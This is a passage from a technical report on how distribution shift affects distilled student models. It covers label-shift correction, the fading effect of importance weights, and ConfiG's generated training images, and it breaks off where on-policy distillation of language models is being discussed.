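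Alsulaimawi recommends an expected calibration error below 5% before using online correction, and recalibrating first if it is above 10%. If the error is still above 15% after that, the confusion matrix is the safer choice. These limits come from small two-class datasets, so they are only a rough guide for 100 classes. By these limits, both ordinary students would need recalibrating. The students trained with calibrated teachers had total calibration errors of 8.7% and 3.6%, so only the second would be ready for online correction.

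The distillation temperature can cause the opposite problem. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* includes experiments with teacher temperatures up to 9 and a student temperature of 1. If a student matches such targets exactly, its ordinary outputs are the softened probabilities. With a teacher temperature of 4, a call that should get 1.2% before correction and 25% afterwards would get 25% and 90%. If teacher and student use the same temperature, matching the softened outputs also makes their ordinary outputs match, so the student inherits the teacher's calibration errors.

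Training on the teacher's top answer alone loses information that recalibration may not recover. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a language model trained this way was calibrated to its teacher's top choices but not to the real data. In the emergency example, the teacher's top answer for every call with a 30% chance of being an emergency is "ordinary". After the shift, most of these calls are emergencies, but a student that has learned the teacher's top answers perfectly cannot distinguish them from calls at 1%.

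The remedy is to calibrate the student itself on held-out labelled data with the training class frequencies, then apply the correction for deployment. Calibrating on data that already have the new frequencies risks correcting for the shift twice.

There is little direct evidence on how well this correction works for distilled students. The label-shift experiments of Sipka and colleagues, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, Hu and Barria, and Alsulaimawi did not include distilled students, and Kim and colleagues did not test label shift. The nearest example is Hinton and colleagues' bias change for the missing threes, but they chose it using the test data. An engineer can run a more relevant test by resampling held-out data to several plausible class mixtures and comparing the student's errors with and without correction.

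### When inputs within a class also change

All of these estimates assume that each class looks the same as before. Suppose emergencies are 60% of calls, but poor phone lines cause the student to flag only 50% of them, down from 80%. If it still flags 10% of non-emergencies, it flags 34% of all calls, and the confusion-matrix estimate is 34% emergencies instead of 60%.

The method can also indicate a label shift that has not happened. If emergencies stay at 5% of calls but background noise raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%, the student flags 32.5% of calls. The method then estimates that 32% of calls are emergencies, and the correction produces even more false alarms. With two classes, the share of flagged calls alone is not enough to distinguish this from a real increase in emergencies.

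Alsulaimawi tested this kind of failure by adding noise to the inputs within each class. On a mammography dataset, the F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.61 at a moderate noise level and below 0.35 at a high one. Slight noise reduced performance by less than 5%.

A small labelled sample from deployment is a good safeguard. If staff check 100 randomly chosen calls and 60 are emergencies, the estimated share of emergencies is 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. This estimate requires no assumption about $p(x|y)$. The same sample gives a rough check on whether the student's flagging rates have changed.

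### Adapting the model to both kinds of shift

Rescaling the outputs is not enough if the inputs have changed. Test-time adaptation changes some of a model's parameters using unlabelled inputs from deployment. *TeST* (Sinha, Gehler and colleagues, 2022) does this through distillation after deployment. It makes two copies of the deployed model and trains one, the teacher, to produce similar features for mildly and strongly altered versions of 64 to 512 new images. It then trains the other copy to match the teacher's predictions on those images. This addresses covariate shift in driving scenes, but it does not estimate class frequencies.

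Many such methods, including TeST, also train the model to make more confident predictions by reducing their entropy. If the model is biased towards classes that were common in training, this can reinforce the bias. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem with a small additional network, the adapter. It receives information about the class frequencies and outputs changes to the model's final features and classification layer.

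Before deployment, Park and colleagues freeze the original model and train the adapter on the source data for three sets of class frequencies: those in the training data, equal frequencies, and the training frequencies in reverse order. During deployment, they estimate the current frequencies from a running average of the model's predictions. The adapter uses this estimate to adjust the last part of the model, while ordinary test-time adaptation updates the normalisation layers to handle changes in the images.

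The test used CIFAR-10-C, which has 15 kinds of image corruption. The original model had trained on clean, long-tailed data, with a loss designed to compensate for the imbalance. TENT adapts a model by minimising entropy, and IABN is a normalisation layer that works better with unbalanced batches. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the first and third columns, the most common test class is 50 times as common as the rarest. The average also includes four other mixtures.

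| Method | Training order | Equal frequencies | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.8 | 44.7 | 33.9 | 45.1 |
| TENT | 80.4 | 43.7 | 20.3 | 49.2 |
| TENT with adapter | 80.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 | 55.2 |
| IABN | 76.2 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| IABN with output adjustment | 78.9 | 58.9 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| IABN with adapter | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 |

TENT helped greatly when the test classes had the same frequency order as in training, but when the order was reversed it did worse than no adaptation. The adapter recovered most of that loss, and with IABN it did much better than adjusting the outputs. The output adjustment used estimated frequencies, though, and Park and colleagues do not report its results with the true ones, so its disadvantage may come partly from poor estimates. The adapter averaged 73.9% with the true frequencies, only 1.3 points more than with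 its own estimates.

The gains were smaller where the researchers had not altered the class frequencies. On DomainNet, whose image styles naturally have different class mixtures, the adapter raised TENT's average accuracy from 70.3% to 71.6%. On VisDA-C, models train on computer-generated images and are tested on real ones. The researchers reversed the class frequencies for the test, and the adapter raised accuracy from 48.7% to 73.0%. Park and colleagues used ordinary classifiers, so these results do not show how well a distilled student would adapt.

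The adapter also corrects less precisely than Bayes' rule, because it receives only one number, which summarises how far the deployment mixture leans towards classes that were common or rare in training. If one rare disease became common while the others stayed rare, the adapter could only shift its predictions towards rare diseases in general, whereas Bayes' rule would raise the probability of that disease alone.

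Running the adapter adds little overhead to a small student. For an 11.2-million-parameter ResNet-18, it adds about 0.12 million parameters and hardly any computation per prediction. But updating the normalisation layers also requires gradients, and a device chosen to run a small model may not have the memory to compute them.

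## When does reweighting not help?

Reweighting training examples changes a student's predictions only by changing what it learns, whereas correcting its outputs changes them directly. If the network fits all of its training data, the weights can end up having no effect. Large weights also make the result depend on a few examples, and reweighting can't add information about a group that is missing from the training set.

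### How weights lose their effect

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the more weight dogs had, the more test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

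The 17 differently weighted models also largely agreed on individual test images, with an average of 82% giving an image the same label. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which are steadier than single networks, but it still suggests that any lasting effect of the weighting was small.

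The effect of the weights faded in the same way when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that the model labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights would still have some effect.

The cause is the shape of the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, let an example's margin $z$ be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. Once the example is well classified, its loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ turns this into

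$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 12 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$. That matters when the margin is 3 but hardly at all when it is 50. A network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its logits, so the margins keep growing and the weights matter less and less.

Suppose a classifier has one emergency at $x=1$ and one ordinary call at $x=-1$, and its log-odds for "emergency" are $\theta x + b$. With equal weights, the decision boundary is at 0. With weights of 12 and 0.42, the best $b$ for a given $\theta$ is about $\tfrac12 \ln(12/0.42) \approx 1.67$, which puts the boundary at $-1.67/\theta$. At $\theta = 5$ this is −0.33, so the classifier labels more of the ambiguous calls as emergencies. At $\theta = 50$ it is −0.03, almost the same as with equal weights.

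Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, for any weights that stay within fixed positive limits. The weights affect only the speed of approach. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so the bound after a million steps is still half the bound after a thousand. This slowness helps explain why weights can still matter when training stops. If no straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights permanently affect where the boundary lies among the overlapping examples.

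In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated many of these experiments on a smaller scale. For cats and dogs, networks trained with weight ratios of up to 128 to 1 converged after about 230 epochs, and all of them then labelled half of the test images as dogs, which was the correct share. Vo also trained two models on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. After 10,000 epochs, the weights still affected logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, but not a small neural network that could separate the crescents.

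Vo's test of covariate shift is much less informative. The task was to tell animals from vehicles after a change in the proportions of cats to dogs or cars to trucks. Test accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance, with or without weights and even without a shift. Vo attributes this to the variety within each class. But Byrd and Lipton's similar network reached 80% to 85% at telling cats from dogs, which should be harder, so a fault in Vo's set-up seems more likely.

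Weights can help in deep networks. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly re-estimate the weights during training and report state-of-the-art results among weighting methods.

### Making the effect last

One remedy is to stop training before the margins grow large. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, has a similar effect. If the penalty held $\theta$ at 5 in the example above, the boundary would stay at −0.33. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit parameter size, and Byrd and Lipton found that it did not preserve the effect of the weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, preserved some of the effect, but they could not establish why. Group DRO also depends on regularisation, since Sagawa and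 colleagues found that it did little for networks that could fit their training data perfectly.

The drawback is that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, an apparently unrelated setting. If a weaker penalty let $\theta$ reach 10, the same weights would move the boundary only half as far. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the penalty so that a weight of 12 has its intended effect, and they have no answer. In one of Vo's tests, where one class had up to 16 times as many training images as the other, weighting did not correct the imbalance with or without L2 regularisation. Xu and colleagues add that regularisation may not improve accuracy even where it restores the effect of the weights, because it also changes the margins.

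Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) uses a loss that falls like $1/z$ instead of $e^{-z}$ when the margin $z$ is large. Since $w/z = 1/(z/w)$, a weight $w$ of 12 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 12, so it matters as much at a margin of 50 as at 3.

They tested this "polynomial" loss on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set but equal numbers in the test set. They also used a small sample of CelebA in which the four groups had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 training images but equal shares of the test set. The table gives average accuracy. Training continued after the networks had fitted every training image, except in the rows with early stopping. The "larger weights" are the usual ones raised to the power of 1.5 for cats and dogs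 and 2 for CelebA.

| Training | Cats and dogs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 60.5 | 79.6 |
| Cross-entropy, weights | 57.8 | 79.3 |
| Cross-entropy, weights, early stopping | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| Polynomial loss, no weights | 56.4 | 78.5 |
| Polynomial loss, weights | 60.4 | 80.7 |
| Polynomial loss, larger weights | 63.0 | 82.7 |
| Polynomial loss, larger weights, early stopping | 63.5 | 85.9 |

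Without early stopping, weighting did not help with cross-entropy, but it raised accuracy with the polynomial loss. Early stopping was just as useful as the polynomial loss and is much simpler. On CelebA, cross-entropy with early stopping was more accurate than the polynomial loss without it.

The polynomial loss needs larger weights because a network responds to them only partially. For linear models with many more features than examples, *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) proves that a weight of $Q$ enlarges the fitted values by a factor of only $Q^{1/(m+2)}$, where $m$ is the power of $z$ in the loss. With $m=1$, a weight of 12 enlarges them by a factor of 2.3. In theory, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues accordingly recommend a weight close to the cube of the usual one in a similar setting, which would turn 12 into 1,728. In practice, they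 used the largest powers that still allowed stable training.

Margin-based losses, such as the earlier one for robust distillation, require a higher logit for the more important class. If they raise the required logit by a fixed amount and the labels are certain, their effect also fades in the long run, because the loss at large margins is again a constant times $e^{-z}$. They can still help in training of ordinary length. With carefully tuned amounts, accuracy on cats and dogs was 66.9%, compared with 57.8% for weighted cross-entropy. A loss that also multiplied the logits by class-specific constants reached 58.6% with settings from the originally recommended range and 69.3% after a wider search.

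Subsampling, which discards examples from the larger classes or groups, avoids the problem because the network cannot fit examples it is not trained on. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling did have a lasting effect. In the CelebA test of Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was 43.1% with weighted cross-entropy, 53.3% with the tuned polynomial loss and 72.1% (standard error 8.6 points) with subsampling, even though balancing the groups left only 132 training images. Subsampling did not help with cats and dogs, where it reached 58.5%.

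### Do small students respond more to weights?

A student too small to fit all of its training data has to make errors somewhere, and weights can influence where. Small students might therefore respond more to weights than large networks do.

In distillation too, reweighting does not change the best solution for a student that can match the teacher on every training input, because the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x_i)\,\|\,s(x_i)\big)$ is zero only at that match for any positive weights. If the student cannot match the teacher on every input, the weights determine how it trades off errors across inputs. Class weights that alter the teacher's probabilities are an exception, because they change the target and so affect students of any size.

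There is some evidence for each step. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) found that small students could not mimic large teachers. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compared image classifiers of different sizes, trained without distillation but with extra weight on minority groups. Models large enough to fit the whole training set were highly inaccurate on the worst group, while models too small to fit it were much more accurate on that group but less accurate on average.

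However, a student that is smaller than its teacher can still be large relative to its training set. The ResNet-18 student in the GroupDistil experiment had about 11 million parameters, and Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so the student could probably fit every image. The argument applies better to very small networks or very large datasets.

The nearest test comes from power electronics. In *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting*, Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10 units to imitate a controller for a power converter. With only 81 parameters, the network could not fit all of its million training inputs, which were spread evenly over the converter's operating range. The researchers recorded which inputs occurred in real operation and gave more weight to training examples similar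 to those inputs.

Weighting reduced the network's error on the recorded inputs by a third, from 0.0385 to 0.0259, but raised its error over the whole range by about 10%, from 0.152 to 0.168. In tests on a real converter, the error in the output voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.62 volts, close to the original controller's 0.59. In another test, the weighted network had a relatively large error until the researchers connected the electrical load, because the weights had given little importance to running without a load.

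This is the kind of compromise the argument predicts, and it occurred in a network that imitates a teacher, although the network matched a single number instead of class probabilities. The researchers also trained networks with 2 to 40 hidden units, with and without weights, but they did so to choose a size. No distillation study appears to have tested whether smaller networks respond more to weights. A direct test would train students of several sizes with and without weights, using the same teacher and data, and check whether the effect of the weights disappears once the students are large enough to fit everything.

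Reweighting could also help less when the student model is small. According to the theory in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026), a low-capacity student learns only the parts of the teacher's knowledge that the data expose and the student can represent. If recognising an emergency requires features that a student cannot compute, extra weight on emergencies will reduce accuracy on other inputs with little benefit.

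### Effective sample size

Even weights that keep their effect have a cost, because they make the training loss a noisier estimate of the deployment loss. Let the losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ be independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their weighted average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}$$

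An ordinary average of $m$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The effective sample size is the value of $m$ at which the two variances are equal:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, this is simply $n$. In the emergency example, 10,000 training calls include 500 emergencies with a weight of 12 and 9,500 ordinary calls with a weight of 0.42. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 73,700, so

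$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{10{,}000^2}{73{,}700} \approx 1{,}360$$

The 10,000 weighted calls therefore estimate the deployment loss about as precisely as 1,360 calls drawn from deployment would. For an error rate of around 10%, the standard error rises from 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 500 emergencies. Doubling the number of ordinary calls to 19,000 and adjusting the weights would raise the effective sample size only to about 1,370, while collecting another 500 emergencies would raise it to about 2,650. Subsampling to the deployment mixture would keep all 500 emergencies but only 333 ordinary calls, for an effective sample size of 833. Subsampling therefore wastes more data than weighting, but its effect doesn't fade.

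The same quantity appears in a bound that Xu and colleagues prove on a neural network's error after a shift. One term of the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2+1}/\sqrt{n}$, where $\chi^2$ measures the difference between the two distributions and $\chi^2+1$ equals the average squared importance weight. In the emergency example this average is 7.4, so the term is as large as it would be with 1,360 examples and no shift.

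Weights for covariate shift can waste far more data, because small changes in many features multiply. Suppose a model has $d$ independent features, each with a standard normal distribution in training, and the mean of each rises by 0.5 in deployment. The average squared weight is then $e^{0.25d}$. Dividing 10,000 examples by this number leaves about 7,800 with one feature, 820 with ten, and less than one with 50.

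### Clipping large weights

The usual remedy for extreme weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit $c$ with $c$. With a limit of 5, the 500 emergencies count as 2,500 instead of 6,000, and the effective sample size rises from 1,360 to about 2,980. But emergencies now make up 38% of the weighted data instead of 60%, so the student trains on the wrong mixture.

Student B from the earlier comparison, which errs on 6% of ordinary calls and 12% of emergencies, has a deployment error of 9.6%. The clipped weights give an expected estimate of 8.3%, which is 1.3 points too low. Student A errs on 2% of ordinary calls and 30% of emergencies, and its expected estimate is 12.8% instead of 18.8%. B still has the lower estimate when weights are clipped at 5, but a limit below about 1.8 would make A look better, even though A is worse in deployment.

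More data reduces the random error but not the bias, so the best limit depends on the size of the training set. With 1,000 calls, clipping at a limit of 5 lowers the typical error in the estimate for B, combining bias and random error, from 2.8 points to 2.2. With 10,000 calls, the same limit raises the error from 0.9 points to 1.4.

Smoothing the weights involves a similar choice. Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues estimated how common each input was by averaging over its neighbourhood. A wider neighbourhood makes the weights more even but less precisely targeted at the important region. They tried five widths and kept the one that gave the best network.

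### When a group is missing from training

Adjusting the weights, by clipping or any other method, doesn't help if the training set has no examples of a group. Popp and colleagues tested this case with LfF, a reweighting method that trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the examples this model does poorly on. LfF can work when the training set contains a few exceptions to the shortcut. But their CelebA-HQ training set contained only young blond women and old men who were not blond, so it had no exceptions. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% with LfF and 57.8% with ordinary training on the labels, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

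The student needs new inputs. A language model can generate its own training text, but an image classifier cannot generate images, so Popp and colleagues use a separate image generator. Their method, ConfiG, looks for images on which the teacher is confident and the student is wrong, reasoning that such disagreements point to what is missing from the training data. When they distilled a student on the biased photographs and compared it with its teacher on the full test set, 96% of the disagreements (2,256 of 2,351) were on groups absent from training.

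In SpuCo Birds, the training set contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and 779 of the 828 disagreements (94%) were on the two combinations it lacked. The test set has equal numbers of all four combinations, so that share would be about 50% if coverage had no effect. Disagreement was about 16 times as frequent on the unseen combinations as on the others.

ConfiG works as follows:

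1. Distil a first student on the real images, so that it picks up their shortcuts.
2. Take a real training image and choose a different class at random. Use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to edit the image towards that class.
3. Adjust the inputs to the diffusion model to reduce
$$s_y(x)^2 + \big(1 - t_y(x)\big)^2$$
where $y$ is the new class, and $s_y$ and $t_y$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give it.
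4. Distil a new student, replacing each real image with a generated one half of the time.

Suppose the new class is "woman" and both models give it a probability of 95%. The quantity in step 3 is then about 0.91, nearly all of it from the student's term. If the hair becomes darker and the student's probability drops to 20% while the teacher's stays at 95%, the quantity falls to 0.04. The search stops when the quantity falls below 0.05 or after ten steps. Keeping the teacher's probability high is meant to ensure that the image still shows a woman.

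### How well ConfiG works

In the main experiments, the teacher was a large CLIP model and the student was ViT-T, a small vision transformer. Popp and colleagues compared ConfiG with six other methods that generate training images with a diffusion model. They gave each method about the same amount of computing, so Diff-Mix, for example, produced 28 images for each one from ConfiG. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first two datasets and average accuracy for BAR, the photographs of sports in unfamiliar places. Student figures are averages over six runs.

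| Training images | CelebA-HQ, worst group | SpuCo Birds, worst group | BAR, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 53.4 | 13.0 | 37.7 |
| GIF | 68.9 | 25.9 | 47.9 |
| DistDiff | 70.3 | 24.1 | 45.9 |
| DA-Fusion | 68.0 | 30.2 | 53.0 |
| Diff-Mix | 70.6 | 32.1 | 59.3 |
| Diff-II | 65.0 | 22.9 | 56.4 |
| ActGen | 75.7 | 26.0 | 55.7 |
| ConfiG, class change only | 87.0 | 33.2 | 44.1 |
| ConfiG, search only | 71.1 | 21.6 | 39.4 |
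| ConfiG, complete | 88.2 | 39.5 | 58.7 |
| *Teacher* | 91.9 | 93.8 | 95.7 |

On CelebA-HQ, ConfiG raised the student's worst-group accuracy by almost 35 points over real images alone, bringing it within 4 points of the teacher and 12.5 points ahead of the best rival. On SpuCo Birds, ConfiG led by 7.4 points, but its worst-group accuracy of 39.5% was below the 50% that random guessing would give. On BAR, it was level with Diff-Mix.

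The search for disagreement contributed little to the result on CelebA-HQ. Changing the class of each photograph gave 87.0%, and the search added 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs. The class change was probably enough because turning a young blond woman into a man while leaving the rest of the picture alone produces a young blond man, one of the missing groups. The search helped more on the other two datasets, where it added 6.3 and 14.6 points over the class change alone.

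Ordinary augmentation can also help a lot. On SpuCo Birds, stronger cropping, flips and Mixup without generated images reached 37.2% worst-group accuracy, close to the 39.5% that ConfiG reached with light cropping. Combining these augmentations with ConfiG raised it to 51.6%. On BAR, adding ConfiG to stronger cropping, flips and AutoAugment raised accuracy from 61.7% to 69.8%. Ordinary augmentations take little compute, so an engineer should try them first and then test whether adding generated images improves the results.

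Generated images also helped uLA, another method of reducing bias without group labels, which had failed on the real images. Its worst-group accuracy was 45.6% on CelebA-HQ and 3.4% on SpuCo Birds. Adding ConfiG's images to the training set raised these figures to 89.1% and 40.9%.

### The need for a reliable teacher

ConfiG depends on the teacher classifying the missing groups correctly. If the teacher, like the student, associated dark hair with men, it would not confidently classify a dark-haired woman as a woman, and the search would not favour images of dark-haired women. The search could also find images that the teacher confidently misclassifies, and the student would learn those errors. However, even with a weaker teacher, whose worst-group accuracy on CelebA-HQ was 75.7%, ConfiG raised the student's mean accuracy over the eight groups from 83.4% to 90.2%.

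Popp and colleagues argue that general-purpose models such as CLIP are suitable teachers for many tasks, but in their bird experiment CLIP needed carefully chosen descriptions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions, and it did poorly with "waterbird" and "landbird", which name the misleading backgrounds. The researchers avoided this by using the names of individual species and then grouping them. They could do so because they already knew the shortcut, whereas ConfiG is meant for cases where nobody does.

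They also prove that suitable generated images reduce $\Omega$, the difference between the student's loss in deployment and in training. The proof keeps the student fixed, so a smaller $\Omega$ need not mean a better student. Student B in the earlier example told men from women by their hair and had a loss of 0.05 in training and 1.52 in deployment. If generated photographs of dark-haired women and blond men replaced half of its training set, its loss on those photographs would be 3.00 and its average training loss would rise to 1.52. $\Omega$ would fall to zero, but the loss in deployment would still be 1.52. The student improves only if it learns from the new photographs and they resemble the missing groups, and the proof does not cover that step.

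With a small labelled sample from deployment, the engineer could check the teacher directly. If the teacher makes many errors on those images, generating more images under its guidance is unlikely to help, and the engineer needs a better teacher or real examples of the missing groups.

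## How does distribution shift affect distilled language models?

A distilled language model can face two mismatches between training and use. Users may bring topics, languages or tasks that its training did not cover. The model also has to continue its own text, although ordinary distillation trains it on text written by a teacher model or by people. Training the model on its own text reduces this second mismatch, but it helps much less reliably with new topics and tasks.

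### How early mistakes accumulate

A language model writes one token at a time. Its input at each step is the prefix, which is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. In ordinary distillation the prefixes come from a fixed collection of texts, but in use the student writes $y_{<t}$ itself. The teacher's probabilities for the next token depend only on the prefix, not on who wrote it. The distribution of inputs therefore changes while the target for each input stays the same, which is covariate shift.

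Suppose a student model writes "7 × 8 = 54" in the middle of a solution. If the teacher never makes this mistake, the teacher's texts contain no examples of how to continue from it, so the student has not been trained for this situation.

In the worst case, such errors grow with the square of the length. Let $\epsilon$ be the highest probability, at any position, that the student writes a wrong token after a prefix the teacher could have written. Suppose also that one mistake makes every later token wrong. Token $t$ can be wrong only if a mistake has occurred by then, which has a probability of at most $t\epsilon$. Over $T$ tokens,

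$$\mathbb{E}[\text{errors}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

On the teacher's prefixes, the expected number of errors in $T$ tokens is at most $\epsilon T$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, the limit for a text of 100 tokens is 0.1 expected errors on the teacher's prefixes and about 5 on the student's. For 1,000 tokens, the limits are 1 and about 500. Real students often recover from a mistake. If each mistake affects at most $k$ tokens, the limit is $k\epsilon T$, which grows only in proportion to the text's length.

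Importance weights are an impractical remedy because the weight of a prefix is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one closely matched pair of models, the student's log-probabilities for its own text exceeded the teacher's by an average of 0.0965 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to about 97 nats, so a typical weight would be around $10^{42}$.

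### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation changes the training text instead. Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, write both kinds of distillation as one objective. In this report's notation, it is

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim r(\cdot|x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(t(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,s(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

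where $r$ is the source of the text. If $r$ is the teacher or a fixed dataset, the distillation is off-policy. If $r$ is the student, it is on-policy. All tokens have the same weight in both cases. Most of the studies below also reverse the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,t)$, which heavily penalises a student for favouring tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely.

One round of training works as follows:

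1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher computes a probability for each token the student wrote, without writing anything itself.
3. The training program computes $A_t = \log t(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \log s(y_t|x,y_{<t})$ for each token.
4. The optimiser makes tokens with a positive $A_t$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_t$ less likely.
5. The updated student writes the next batch.

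If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, $A_t$ is 0.69. If the teacher gives it 4%, $A_t$ is −2.30. In the multiplication example, the teacher's low probability for "54" makes the student less likely to repeat the mistake, and its probabilities for the following tokens help the student learn to recover. If the student's error rate on its own prefixes falls to $\epsilon$, its expected number of errors over $T$ tokens is at most $\epsilon T$.

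Producing this text takes a lot of compute. For Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student, generating and scoring the responses took 76% of each training step.

### How closely must the text match the student?

To save time and memory, engineers often generate the responses with a compressed copy of the student or a copy from several updates earlier, so the text doesn't quite match what the current student would generate. Yu and colleagues measured this mismatch as the KL divergence per token between the copy and the student. The teacher was a version of the same 7-billion-parameter model with further training in mathematics.

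The student trained for 200 steps with each type of copy, and its divergence from the teacher was then measured on 530 held-out problems. A run failed if this divergence was at least 20% higher than after training with the standard copy and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

| Copy that wrote the text | Mismatch, nats per token | Change in final divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0008 | – |
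| Twelve configurations that passed | up to 0.184 | −5.0% to +6.4% |
| Strong random noise in the weights | about 0.39 | about +23% |
| Compression of every layer | 0.56 to 0.68 | +54% to +60% |

Training therefore tolerated more than 200 times the standard mismatch. Copies up to eight updates old were well within this range, with a mismatch of 0.0028. Two reinforcement learning methods, which reward the whole response for a correct answer, broke down at about 12 and 60 times the standard mismatch.

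Part of the explanation is that $A_t$ is zero at every token once the student matches the teacher, whoever wrote the text. A reward for correct answers doesn't vanish at that point, so the wrong mixture of responses can keep updating the model in the wrong direction.

The limit varies between student models. When Yu and colleagues compressed every layer of the copy for a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the mismatch was 0.36 to 0.39 over the first 100 steps. The final divergence was more than five times the standard figure, and accuracy fell by about 11 points.

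Two methods that adjust the update at each token did not help. They can't change which prefixes the copy produces, and the error from those prefixes grew 5.3 times between a passing and a failing level of noise, while the error at individual tokens grew 2.1 times. Weighting whole responses could correct the prefixes, but Yu and colleagues estimate that even at the lowest noise level, one effective example would take about $10^{27}$ responses.

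None of the tested configurations used teacher-written text, so these results don't show that it would be much worse. It might work nearly as well for models this similar, since the student's initial divergence from its teacher, 0.0965 nats per token, was already below the tolerated mismatch of 0.184.

### A test on unfamiliar search tasks

If on-policy distillation prepares students for unfamiliar inputs, its advantage should grow as the test data differ more from the training data. Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) made this prediction in *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* for rerankers, which are models that sort search results. Their rerankers also follow written instructions, such as to prefer certain sources.

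The teacher had 4 billion parameters and the student 1 billion. In the on-policy method, the student samples eight rankings for each query, and the teacher's document scores determine each ranking's reward. The student learns to favour rankings with above-average rewards. In the main offline alternative, the student learns to imitate the teacher's scores on fixed examples.

The validation queries came from the same eight datasets as the training queries. MAIR is a separate benchmark of 126 search tasks, and MAIR-11 consists of 11 of its subsets, with 869 queries. The table gives nDCG@6, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first six results.

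| Training of the student | Validation | MAIR-11 | All MAIR tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, all scores together | 0.7608 | 0.7212 | 0.6564 |
| Offline, pairs of documents | 0.7514 | 0.7416 | 0.6521 |
| On-policy, matching the teacher's distribution | 0.7476 | 0.7386 | 0.6657 |
| On-policy, rewards from the teacher | 0.7624 | 0.7670 | 0.6808 |

The reward method led the main offline method by only 0.002 on validation, but by 0.046 on MAIR-11 and 0.024 on all of MAIR. This agrees with the prediction. The 0.024 lead is the better guide to new tasks in general, since the full benchmark covers far more tasks.

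The result isn't evidence about accumulating errors, however, because the student scores every document before it samples a ranking, so a bad choice for first place doesn't change any later input. On-policy sampling also wasn't enough by itself. On MAIR-11, the on-policy version that matched the teacher's distribution scored slightly below offline training on pairs. Sampling did matter when combined with rewards, since a student trained with similar rewards on rankings sampled from the teacher scored 0.7356 on MAIR-11, 0.031 lower than the one trained on its own rankings.

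Part of the advantage may come from imitating a flawed teacher less closely. The teacher scored 0.7422 on validation but 0.6880 on MAIR-11, below the student's 0.7119 before any training. Most of the teacher's decline came from two of the 11 subsets, and Prabhakar and colleagues attribute a substantial part of their student's gain to correcting those failures. Most of the comparisons used a single training run, so the small differences between methods are uncertain.

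### New languages, harder problems and other domains

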